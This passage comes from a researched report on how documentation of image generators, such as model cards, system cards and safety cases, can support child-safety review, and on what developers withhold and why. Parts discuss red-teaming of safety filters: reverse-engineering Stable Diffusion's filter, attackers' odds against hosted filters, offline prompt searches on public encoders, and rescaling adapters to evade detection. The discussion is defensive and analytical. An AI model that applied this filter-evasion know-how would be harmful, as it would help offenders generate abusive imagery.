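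Africa and colleagues also checked whether an offender could evade their method by rescaling an adapter's parameters. On ordinary adult content, rescaling cut the AUROC of a rival classifier, which read the raw parameters, from 0.920 to 0.832. It didn't hurt their method, which also reads the parameters but uses only a direction, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Their method doesn't require running the generator, so it would take less compute on a large site.

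Both methods could help a hosting site catch an adapter with a false description. But they screen only adapters, so they can't verify a claim that an unmodified generator is unable to produce CSAM.

### Cards as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators in fields such as nuclear power and offshore oil write them for regulators. The writer divides a top-level claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The writer also has to argue that the test results are good enough, whereas a model card presents results and leaves that judgment to the reader.

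A developer might claim that its image generator for schools will show a pupil an unsafe picture in no more than one of every 10,000 requests. Model card entries could support most of the argument for this claim.

| Step in the argument | Card entry used as evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| The school's tool runs the version that the developer tested | Version and hash of each component | Compare the hashes |
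| The generator seldom makes unsafe pictures | Test results with the filters off | Repeat with new prompts |
| The filter catches most of those it does make | Recall on this generator's pictures | Run the filter on independently labelled pictures |
| Pupils cannot switch the filter off | List of removable parts and who controls them | Inspect the tool |
| Few pupils make risky requests | None | Review a sample of real requests |

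The last row can decide the outcome. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in instant mode, 0.87% of deliberately risky prompts led to an unsafe picture. If a school's tool performed equally well and all other requests were harmless, it would meet the limit only if

$$q \times 0.0087 \le 0.0001$$

where $q$ is the share of requests that resemble the test prompts. This means that $q$ can't exceed about 1.1%. The generator's developer doesn't know the figure for a particular school, so the school or its supplier has to provide it.

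A safety case that the developer writes and nobody checks has the same weakness as a card, and one false recall figure can undermine the whole argument. Its advantage is that it shows a reviewer with limited time which entries matter most. In this example, an independent test is worth doing for the filter's recall but not for the autoencoder's compression factor.

### Holding the author to the card

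Defenders of cards reply that authors can be held to what they write in a card, even if no one has verified it. CompVis named LAION's data in 2022, and Thiel's team was able to check that data the following year. Customers, journalists and former employees can also later compare published claims with the facts. Cards may also matter in court. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which studies who is liable when users make CSAM, finds that the answer may depend on a model's intended purpose and its moderation policies, and a card can record both.

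Fewer developers will write a false entry if it can lead to a lawsuit or lost customers. In the earlier example, 80% of developers had filtered their data, but every developer claimed to have done so. If fear of exposure meant that only one in ten of the others lied, a reader could be about 98% sure of the claim without checking it. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the deterrent should be weakest for claims that nobody expects to be able to check, such as the absence of particular images.

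The same fear also encourages developers to be vague. When OpenAI called its biology monitor's recall "comparable" to that of its text systems, it gave outsiders no number to disprove. Kale and colleagues expect mandatory disclosures to be vague too unless there are clear standards for auditing them. Outsiders can more easily hold a developer to an entry that involves another organization. For example, if a developer writes that it checked its training data in March 2026 against a list from the Internet Watch Foundation, a reader can ask the foundation whether it supplied the list.

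## The case for limiting what is published

A precise entry in a model card is easier for an auditor to check, but it may also help a competitor, a copyright lawyer or an offender. OpenAI made the best-known statement of this concern in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes a language model. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons for withholding the architecture, hardware, computing power used in training, training method and how it built the dataset. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, omits most of the same details without giving a reason.

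Developers and their defenders give four main reasons for withholding details: to protect trade secrets, to avoid copyright suits, to keep filters secure, and to avoid guiding offenders to poorly protected models. Each reason is convincing for some entries in a model card and weak for others.

### Trade secrets

Many developers build generators from similar parts, so much of a company's advantage may lie in its choice of training data. A company might test hundreds of image collections to find the few that improve how its generator renders hands or lettering. A rival that saw the final list could skip that testing.

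xAI, the company behind Grok, made this argument when it sued to block a California law on training-data disclosure. Its datasets, it said, are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2026) summarises the company's claim that developers invest heavily in finding good sources that competitors aren't using. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* lists the details that xAI wants to protect: the datasets' sources, their sizes, the types of data and how they serve the model's purpose. In September 2026, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

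Information is generally a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret and it has economic value because the public doesn't know it, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). A list of carefully chosen data sources could meet that test, and so could the steps for cleaning the data. A lawyer quoted in Finnegan's *What xAI’s Challenge to California’s Generative AI Disclosure Law Means* (2026) said those steps could expose a company's competitive strategy.

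Other entries fail the test. The names of an open-weight model's components aren't secret if anyone can read them in the files. A rival gains nothing by learning that a developer checked its images for CSAM, since the rival can get fingerprint lists from the same child-protection organisations. The measured error of a data filter shows how well the filter works but not how to build one. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge who first considered xAI's case accepted that dataset details could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found the company's argument too general.

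Openness does not appear to be ruinous, since at least one large company has chosen it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave IBM 95 points out of 100 for transparency, and gave xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each. They concluded that the gap mostly reflects how much each company prioritizes transparency. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and may have less to lose from disclosure than a company competing for consumers.

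### Copyright suits

When a developer names its image sources, artists whose work is in them learn whom they could sue. Copyright suits can be expensive, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Even a short summary can help a claimant. Popular AI points out that an illustrator could learn from one which dataset to search and when the developer collected it. The Open Markets Institute, which supports disclosure, lists finding potential copyright problems among the benefits.

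A developer may believe that its training was lawful and still not want to publish details that could lead to years in court, especially if less open rivals avoid the same suits. This is a real disadvantage of disclosure, but it falls on the developer, and secrecy does not protect the people a generator might harm. It also applies to only a few entries, mainly the names of sources, the collection dates and the licences, since a photographer cannot sue over an entry such as a filter's recall.

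Developers rarely cite the risk of lawsuits as a reason for withholding details. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* mentions competition and safety but not lawsuits, so outsiders have to infer the motive. They can test it by looking at a developer that has licensed its images and has much less to fear from their owners.

### What Getty Images publishes

Getty Images offers a generator based on Fibo, a model from the company Bria. Its card, last updated in April 2026, states that Getty Images and its partners own or license all of the training data. It lists 18 suppliers besides Getty Images, including Alamy, Freepik and Bridgeman Images, and gives October 2023 as the data's end date. Contributors whose pictures went into the training set receive a yearly share of the revenue, and customers get legal indemnity for the images they generate.

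xAI calls information like Getty Images' supplier list a trade secret. Getty Images can publish its list partly because a rival would still have to negotiate its own licences. Nothing about the technology prevented disclosure, which suggests that legal risk is a big reason other developers don't disclose their sources. One company's example can't prove this, and Getty Images also benefits from the list as advertising, because its customers worry about copyright.

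Getty Images' card omits the size of the dataset and whether anyone checked the images for CSAM. It includes a warning that the prompt and image filters may block safe content or miss unsafe content, but no error rate for any filter. A safety reviewer would want this missing information most, and copyright risk gives Getty Images no reason to omit it. Perhaps the company left it out because customers seldom ask how much unsafe content the filters catch and are more concerned about lawsuits.

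The card also describes the borrowed components less completely than the pictures. It names the text encoder as SmolLM3-3B, a language model, and the autoencoder as the one from Wan 2.2, but it doesn't describe the training data for either. The assurance about licensed data therefore seems to cover only the images used to train the generator. The card also states that the training data included no synthetic data, although an outside vision-language model wrote the captions for the Fibo dataset. The card doesn't name that model.

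### Keeping filters secret

Stable Diffusion's developers described how their output filter works but kept part of it secret. Their *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, which DeepInfra reproduces, explains that the filter uses CLIP to compare each finished picture with a fixed set of unwanted concepts, each with its own hand-set weight. The concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter".

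The list of what Stable Diffusion's safety filter blocked stayed secret for only a few months. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter and found that it ignored violence and gore. Secrecy had little chance of working because the filter ran on the user's own computer, where an attacker could delete it or test it thousands of times without anyone noticing. Deployers who trusted the model card could not tell that the list left out violence.

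Secrecy is more useful for a hosted service, which can watch for repeated attempts. OpenAI, for example, suspends some accounts when it detects a pattern of biological misuse. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of getting past the filters and the service closes the account after $k$ attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A hosted service might reasonably withhold its blocklists, its thresholds and any prompts that still get past its safeguards, because publishing them could make each attack more likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker gets ten attempts with a 2% chance each. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If a published blocklist or policy text raised the chance per attempt to 20%, the overall chance would be about 89%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can't open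 new accounts.

Recall is different because attackers can learn from it how often they will fail, but not which prompts will succeed. If attempts are independent, an attacker facing a filter with recall $r$ needs $1/(1-r)$ attempts on average, which is 100 for a recall of 99% and 2.5 for a recall of 60%. Developers with good filters have a reason to publish their recall, since a high figure should discourage attackers. The security argument for withholding recall is strongest when the filter is bad, but that is also when deployers most need the figure.

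OpenAI already publishes some results of this kind. Its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports that, for one of the product's two models, 2.86% of test prompts about wrongdoing led to an unsafe picture, compared with 0.35% of political ones. In November, OpenAI (2026) also published a card for its CSAM image classifier, with sections on test results, performance by demographic group and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that this openness helps protect children, because platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers whose makers were reluctant to publish evidence. Co-author Margaret Mitchell led the original model card proposal. If OpenAI can publish test results for a filter that determined offenders try to evade, it is hard to see why it can't give a figure for its biology monitor.

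Publishing component names carries some risk too. An attacker who knows that a hosted generator uses a public text encoder can download the encoder and look for misleading prompts offline. Kale and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on Stable Diffusion that needed no queries to the generator. But developers seem to think the risk is small. Getty Images names its encoder, and OpenAI says it uses Thorn's classifier and fingerprint library to look for CSAM in uploads.

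### Guiding offenders to weak models

Kale and colleagues, who favour more disclosure, acknowledge that transparency about models "also enables offenders to discover vulnerable ones". Offenders already work together to get around safeguards. If the card for an open-weight model stated that nobody had filtered the training data for CSAM, one offender could read it and tell the others.

Offenders don't need the card, though, because they can download a model and test it, ignoring the laws that stop reviewers from doing the same. Kale and colleagues also note that hosting sites and search engines make harmful models easy to find. The entry might save an offender an afternoon of testing, but it could be the only evidence a law-abiding deployer has. Leaving it blank doesn't hide much either, because once careful developers start to report their checks, a blank entry will point offenders to the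 same unprotected models.

The case for withholding details is much stronger when they lead directly to illegal material. One example is a list of the abuse images that a developer removed from a dataset. LAION took care not to reveal this information when it cleaned LAION-5B. Another example is a list of generators that offenders have trained on abuse images. Hosting sites can use hashes to block those models without telling the public where to find them.

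### Showing different readers different things

A developer can share an entry with some readers without publishing it. The table shows one way to divide a card.

| Entry | Best reason to withhold it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Component names and versions | Attackers can study a public encoder offline | Everyone |
| Whether the developer checked for CSAM, and whose lists it used | Offenders may look for unchecked models | Everyone |
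| Recall and false-positive rate | Attackers may look for weak filters | Everyone |
| Measured error of data filters | Rivals learn how well the cleaning worked | Everyone |
| Names of data sources | Trade secrets and copyright suits | Everyone if licensed; otherwise at least a regulator |
| Detailed cleaning steps | Trade secrets | Regulator or auditor |
| Threshold and full policy text of a hosted filter | Attackers can adapt their prompts | Business customers and vetted testers |
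| Prompts that still get past a filter | Anyone can copy them | Vetted testers, until the developer fixes the problem |
| Links to suspected abuse images | They lead to illegal material | Child-protection hotlines and police |

The names of data sources are the hardest entry to classify as public or confidential, because there are strong reasons to withhold them and the public has a strong interest in knowing them. One compromise is to publish a summary and give a regulator the names in a confidential annex. Sokhansanj describes disclosure to regulators, along with the right to redact trade secrets, as a safety valve that may undercut some of the aims of transparency. The abuse images in LAION-5B illustrate the risk of a confidential annex. If CompVis had named the dataset only in such an annex, outsiders might never have connected those images to Stable Diffusion, and a regulator would have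 had to think of searching the dataset on its own.

The public summary may also end up containing only an assurance. Kale and colleagues found no public card for Runway's Gen-4.5 video generator. In the company statement *Our Approach to Child Safety*, McDowell (2026) writes that Runway considers child safety "at every level", which gives readers nothing to measure. Developers could partly address this by listing every entry in the public summary and marking the confidential ones, so that readers can tell a withheld answer from a missing one. They could also publish a hash of the annex, which would reveal whether it was later changed.

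Another option is to give details only to customers, under a confidentiality agreement. This suits a filter's threshold, which a business needs to set up its product. It would also partly answer an argument in Tech Policy Press that companies can't assess their own legal exposure from AI tools without some transparency. But a person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake usually isn't a customer of the company that made the generator. The agreement could also stop a customer who finds a fault from warning others, and it wouldn't keep the details from an offender who is a customer. The approach barely works for open-weight models, because people can often download them without signing anything.

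The third option is to share sensitive details only with vetted testers. Similarly, OpenAI said in 2023 that it would give more technical details about GPT-4 to third parties who could advise it on the trade-off between secrecy and openness. It already vets users of its new CSAM classifier. Anyone can read the model card, but an organisation has to apply to use the classifier. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), approval requires a way to review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

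If the developer chooses the vetted testers, it can pick friendly ones or limit what they may report. A third party can collect the information instead, as Thorn does for companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, which agreed to report regularly on their child-safety commitments. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) gathers these accounts, but Thorn also supplies OpenAI with detection tools, so it isn't a fully independent reviewer. Kale and colleagues warn that giving more people access to sensitive material increases the risk of leaks and misuse, but they still favour access for vetted institutions, with strict rules on what each may see. Those rules would matter most for working attack prompts and links to abuse images, and less for a filter's recall, which would do little damage if leaked.

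## Whether training-data facts predict what a generator can produce

Supporters of component-level cards think reviewers can learn what a generator might produce by reading about its training images. Supporters of system cards prefer to test the output, because a generator can produce things that appear in none of its training images. The evidence so far suggests that facts about training data often predict which way a model's behaviour will shift, but seldom show that the model can't produce something.

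### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 is obsolete, but the side effects OpenAI measured from its training-data filters are still relevant. In a 2022 post, OpenAI explained how it removed violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. For each category, staff wrote a specification, gathered a few hundred examples that matched it and a few hundred that didn't, and trained a classifier on them.

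To reduce the classifier's false alarms, they then had people label images it had flagged. To find violations it was missing, they trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which violating images those versions tended to miss, and had people label similar images from the rest of the dataset.

OpenAI set the filters' final thresholds to favour recall over precision, since it is easier to train a model on something later than to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break the policy. To test the filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. The filtered copy generally made less explicit pictures, though OpenAI didn't say how much less.

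The filters also affected prompts that had nothing to do with sex or violence. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data generated more images of men than women, while the model trained on filtered data generated almost only men. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but reduced that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in more sexualised contexts and that the classifiers might also be biased.

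Its remedy was to make the model learn more from pictures that resembled the missing ones. Another classifier estimated whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and OpenAI gave the image this weight in training:

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier puts the chance of "unfiltered" at 80%, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the image counts as if it appeared four times. With these weights, both words were within about 1% of their original frequency. Captions only roughly describe what images show, but a card that reported the 14% drop without the reweighting would have misled readers.

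Changes outside the model can also make facts about the training data a poor guide to what the product generates. Later in 2022, OpenAI changed how the service handled prompts like "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender. After that, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad data filters, partly because they had removed so many images of women, and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. By default, that model's pictures of people skewed white, female and young. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the looser filters contributed to this.

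### Duplicates and copied images

Generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Memorisation can infringe copyright or expose a private photograph. OpenAI tested for this by generating images from 50,000 training captions and comparing each with the original picture, and found a few hundred copies. Almost all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the training data, such as the same clock showing different times.

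OpenAI sorted the images into 1,024 groups of similar pictures and searched for duplicates only within each group, because comparing every pair would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. In a trial, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and repeating the search with five different groupings found 97%. Removing the duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter, yet human judges slightly preferred the model trained on what was left. That model copied nothing on the same 50,000 prompts, so the true copying rate for prompts of this kind is probably below 0.006%.

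In Stable Diffusion, a fact about the training data predicted the model's behaviour. According to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research, Carlini and colleagues found that they could extract images more easily if the training data contained more copies of them.

But *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) found that duplicates don't fully explain copying. The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 always reads 77 units of text. If a prompt is shorter, the software fills the rest by repeating the marker that ends the prompt. CLIP learned to summarise a whole caption at that marker, so a short prompt gives the denoiser dozens of near-copies of one summary. Every previously reported case of copying involved a prompt short enough to produce more than 30 of these near-copies.

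Kim and No tested 458 prompts that reliably made Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image. Changing the filler and hiding the end marker largely stopped the copying, without retraining or loss of quality. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different encoder that doesn't fill the space in this way, and it rarely makes exact copies. It also differs from version 1.4 in other respects, so the direct test on 1.4 is stronger evidence. Kim and No say that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation.

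A reviewer who wants to judge the risk of copying therefore needs to know how the developer removed duplicates and how the encoder handles short prompts. A deployer may be unable to change the deduplication. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) points out that people who build on an already trained model cannot control its original training, and proposes a way to reduce copying during generation.

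### Combining things the model never saw together

Users want generators to combine ideas that rarely appear together in training data, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The same ability worries child-safety researchers, because a model might combine two kinds of legal picture into an illegal one. Kale and colleagues tested how much data a model needs to combine concepts, using hair colour and eyeglasses as harmless stand-ins.

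Researchers trained models with 295 million parameters on small pictures from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. Each model saw 4,000 people with one hair colour and no glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 people with glasses and another hair colour. In the first test, the people without glasses were blonde, and the models generated blonde people wearing glasses even though no training picture showed one. About 0.1% of the output showed this combination when training included 750 pictures of people with glasses, and 1.5% did with 1,000, so a third more of these pictures made the combination about 15 times more common.

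*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), an earlier study of diffusion models on synthetic images, suggests why the rise is so sharp. A model has to get both concepts right in the same picture. If it manages them with probabilities $a$ and $b$, then as a rough approximation

$$P(\text{both}) \approx a \times b$$

If both probabilities rise from 10% to 40%, the combined rate rises from 1% to 16%. The study also found that the ability to combine concepts can appear long after a model has mastered its training images, and that rare concepts need much more training. A developer could therefore enable a model to produce new combinations by training it longer on the same data.

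The first test measured tendency, or how often the combination appeared without special effort to produce it. Kale and colleagues also measured capability, using a sampling procedure designed to produce the combination. With that procedure, models trained on only 64 pictures of glasses drew black-haired people with glasses 9% of the time, and models trained on 250 did so 27% of the time. The hair colour differed between the tests, so the sampling procedure may not account for the whole gap. But the gap is large enough that a reviewer shouldn't take a low rate in ordinary use as proof that a model lacks an ability, especially if determined people will look for it.

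These models are small and generate neatly cropped faces, and glasses are probably easier to add to a face than most things. Kale and colleagues don't know how the threshold changes in larger models. They think partially cleaning a dataset may help, but the cleaning would have to be very thorough.

### Removing pictures of children

Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend that developers keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies pledged to follow their recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data would prevent a generator from producing such material.

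They first compared more than 20 ways to detect children in captioned images. The best one combined a vision-language model with a list of 556 words and found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a hand-labelled sample. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children, partly because it matched listed words inside longer ones, such as "brat" in "celebration".

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
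| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of pictures of children that the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of all images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Estimated pictures of children remaining | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed after filtering | 12 | 9 |

The last row comes from models that the team trained from scratch on each dataset, with and without the filter. The models used the Stable Diffusion 1 design, with a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder. Testing for abuse images would have been illegal, so the team tested whether the models could generate a child wearing glasses and had people judge the pictures. The number of attempts is the smallest that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. A result of 12 means that between 22% and 24% of attempts succeeded, even though the filter had removed almost 94% of the pictures of children.

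Filtering made the models fail more often, and the children they drew looked about 15 years old on average, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered models. Perhaps the filter missed teenagers more often than small children. A reviewer who knew only that the developer had filtered images of children out of the training data would have correctly predicted the direction of the change, but might have wrongly assumed that the model could no longer draw children.

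Further training removed most of the remaining protection, leaving the filtered models needing at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's release. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training on pictures of it, the model generated Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. The character's absence from the original training data therefore predicted what the model could produce as supplied, but not what an altered copy could produce. The researchers conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

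The filter also degraded images of related subjects. Models trained on filtered LAION-Face were worse at generating playgrounds, their images of women looked more like paintings, and the mothers in their images looked older. Standard quality scores barely changed, so a card that reported only those scores would not have shown these effects.

The study's main weakness is that it uses glasses as a stand-in for sexual content. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that sexual content is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ between the two. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a hosted service would have other safeguards.

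A much broader filter seems to have worked better. OpenAI removed all people from the training data for a small public version of GLIDE, and *GLIDE* (2021) reports that testers couldn't get it to draw a recognisable human. But when they used an unfiltered CLIP model to guide it, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions, so a component trained on other data had restored part of what the filter removed. Such a broad filter is also impractical for most products, which need a generator that can draw people.

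### How the share of unsafe images matters

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, varied only the share of unsafe images in a training set. They trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on about eight million images, then gave it 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. They used the LlavaGuard classifier to assess the safety of both the training images and the output.

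| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, harmless prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |

A larger share of unsafe training data led to more unsafe images, but only when people were trying to get them. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but showed the same trend.

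The share of unsafe images in the training data affected unsafe output more than their number did. The 1.2% dataset contained 96,000 unsafe images. When the team put the same 96,000 into a dataset of one million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A dataset of one million with only 12,000 unsafe images, again 1.2%, gave 21.5%, which was not significantly different from the larger dataset's 20.6%. The number of unsafe images left in the data is therefore hard to interpret if a model card doesn't also give the size of the dataset.

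The rate in the first row was 16.6% even though that model had trained on no images that LlavaGuard considered unsafe. Unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed don't seem to be the main reason, because the rate fell only to 13.6% when the team rebuilt the dataset to include only pictures that all four classifiers accepted. Swapping the text encoder for SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to avoid unsafe meanings, lowered the original 16.6% to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues think the denoiser builds much of the remaining unsafe content by combining parts of safe pictures, as in the experiments with glasses.

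Later training can also undo the benefit of filtering. The team trained the cleanest model further on a small set of attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers rated safe. The share of its output that was unsafe rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, about the same as for the model first trained on 5% unsafe data. A reviewer who knew only about the first dataset would have expected a much safer model.

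Generated nudity and sexual content closely followed the unsafe share of the training data, but generated hate and self-harm content showed no significant link to it. A model needs training images that show roughly what a naked body looks like to draw one, whereas a hateful picture may consist of ordinary objects in a particular arrangement. "Unsafe" here means flagged by the classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues didn't test illegal content, and warn against drawing conclusions about it.

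### What a filter with 99% recall leaves behind

Suppose a developer collects a billion images, 0.01% of them harmful, and runs a filter with 99% recall. The same calculation as for LAION's earlier filter gives the number of harmful images left:

$$10^9 \times 0.0001 \times (1-0.99) = 1{,}000$$

It is hard to say whether 1,000 pictures is a lot. That is one in a million of the training images, a proportion thousands of times smaller than any non-zero one that Friedrich and colleagues tested. But *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated that three versions of Stable Diffusion could imitate a person's face or an art style once their training datasets of billions of images contained 200 to 600 examples of it.

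Verma and colleagues estimated this threshold without training new models. They counted how often each of several hundred celebrities, politicians and art styles appeared in the data, generated 1,000 images of each, and looked for the count at which the resemblance jumped. Their method assumes, among other things, that all faces are about equally easy to learn and that every picture of a person is equally useful. The threshold is therefore approximate and may not apply to newer models.

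A reviewer would want the 1,000 remaining images broken down by subject. The model can probably imitate a person who appears in all of them, but it may learn little from any one image if their subjects are unrelated. Even one image of real abuse, like those in LAION-5B, is unacceptable regardless of what the model learns from it.

The remainder is also only as accurate as the two estimates behind it. If 0.1% of the images were harmful instead of 0.01%, the filter would leave 10,000 harmful images. Spot checks are a weak way to catch such a mistake. Even at the 0.01% rate, a developer who checked 10,000 random images before filtering would have a 37% chance of finding nothing harmful, so finding nothing after filtering proves very little.

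OpenAI relied on an even smaller check for GLIDE, testing its filter on 1,024 images and finding no people among those it let through. A sample of that size can't rule out that about 0.3% of the filtered images still showed people, which would be 300,000 in every 100 million. The model's failure to draw people was much better evidence that the filter had worked.

### Which entries help a reviewer

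Two technical reports from May 2026 show the difference between an uninformative entry and a useful one. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), on a Chinese image generator, says that a pretrained classifier detected and removed potentially inappropriate images, but gives no error rate or image count. *MONET* (2026), on an open dataset, gives a count for each step. Its developers first dropped 1.29 million images that were missing from the safe edition of Re-LAION. They then removed another 1.19 million that at least one of several detectors flagged, leaving 118.6 million. Finally, they took a few known sexual images, inspected the 100 most similar pictures in the dataset, and found nothing harmful. This kind of search is more likely than a random spot check to find harmful images that the filters missed.

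Even these counts don't show how many harmful images remain. To estimate that, a reader also needs the detectors' combined recall, which is the share of harmful images that at least one detector catches. Combined recall depends on how often the detectors miss the same images, as it does for the two layers of filters in ChatGPT Images 2.0.

The CC3M experiment shows what a reviewer could do with a full entry.

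| Entry | What the CC3M entry would contain | What a reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| General claim | "We filtered out images of children" | Almost nothing |
| Filter's recall and false-positive rate | 93.9% and 35.0% | Many children remain, and many harmless pictures are gone |
| Estimated remainder | About 9,800 of 1.65 million images | The model can probably still draw children |
| Related concepts kept | Adults, and people wearing glasses | Test whether the model combines them with children |
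| Related concepts lost | Some pictures of mothers and playgrounds | Test these subjects separately |
| Later training data | None for the first test | Repeat the tests if anyone trains the model further |

Reviewers can use the entries to choose which tests to run, but they still need to run them. The row on related concepts is probably the most useful. Developers could fill it in without new measurements, because a developer that removes sexual images and keeps images of children, or does the reverse, knows which it did.

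Newer training methods could further weaken the link between data and output. *Pristine Models* (2026) proposes training on all the data while steering what the model learns from unsafe images into a part the developer can remove. In its experiments, this suppressed the chosen concepts and kept the image quality gained from training on everything. A card for such a model could accurately list unsafe images in the training data, and a reader might wrongly infer that the released model can reproduce them. The card would therefore need an entry for the removable part, just as it would for a removable filter.

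## How complete published cards are

Few published cards contain the entries a safety reviewer would most want. Some developers publish no card, some leave fields empty, and some fill them with uninformative text. Researchers who count missing information often group these failings together, although an empty field at least makes the omission obvious.

### An audit of 14 generators

The most relevant count comes from Kale and colleagues, who audited 14 widely used image and video generators by hand. They picked the models from two public leaderboards, looked for a public model card or system card for each, and noted whether the card reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit sexual content or CSAM.

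| Generators | Public card | Children | Explicit content | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, Sora 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DALL·E 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image | Yes | No | No | No |
| Runway Gen-4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma | No | – | – | – |

Nine of the generators had a card, but only the two Sora cards addressed CSAM. Kale and colleagues caution that a company may have safeguards it hasn't documented. The sample is also small and limited to popular models, so it doesn't show how well developers document the many lesser-known ones.

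Yes-or-no coding also hides a lot of detail, and the audit doesn't define what counts as reporting an evaluation. Google writes in its *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) that it tested for "explicit sexualization" and that separate specialist teams tested content safety, "including child safety". The audit marks both as "no". That is defensible if an evaluation counts only when the developer publishes results, because Google gives none. Under a looser rule, at least three of the nine cards would count as covering children, instead of two.

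The "no" for FLUX.1 is also questionable because FLUX.1 is a family of models and the audit doesn't specify which one it covers. NVIDIA hosts a card for FLUX.1 Kontext dev, an image editor in that family. The card describes tests in which outside testers tried to get 21 intermediate versions of the Kontext models to produce CSAM and sexual images of people without their consent. Someone who read only the audit would think that Black Forest Labs had published nothing on the subject.

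Midjourney, one of the five companies without a card, published a summary of its training data in March 2026. The summary has no test results and doesn't describe what the models do badly, so it isn't a model card. Grok Imagine still appears to have no card, and it is unclear whether Runway, Pika or Luma has published one. Google hasn't changed the Imagen 4 card since May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

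### Larger counts

Other researchers have covered more models, but few of those models generate images. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) assesses 100 model cards from Hugging Face. For each of 11 categories, it records whether the card covers the subject in detail, only mentions it, or leaves it out.

More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and out-of-scope uses. Only interpretability, at about 20%, was below half, so the figures in Mamirov and colleagues' text only partly support their statement that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%". The bigger problem seems to be that many of the safety entries were superficial. With only 100 cards, these percentages could be off by up to ten points, even if the sample was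 random.

The team also found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. A program that looks for standard headings would therefore miss many entries and could make cards look less complete than they are.

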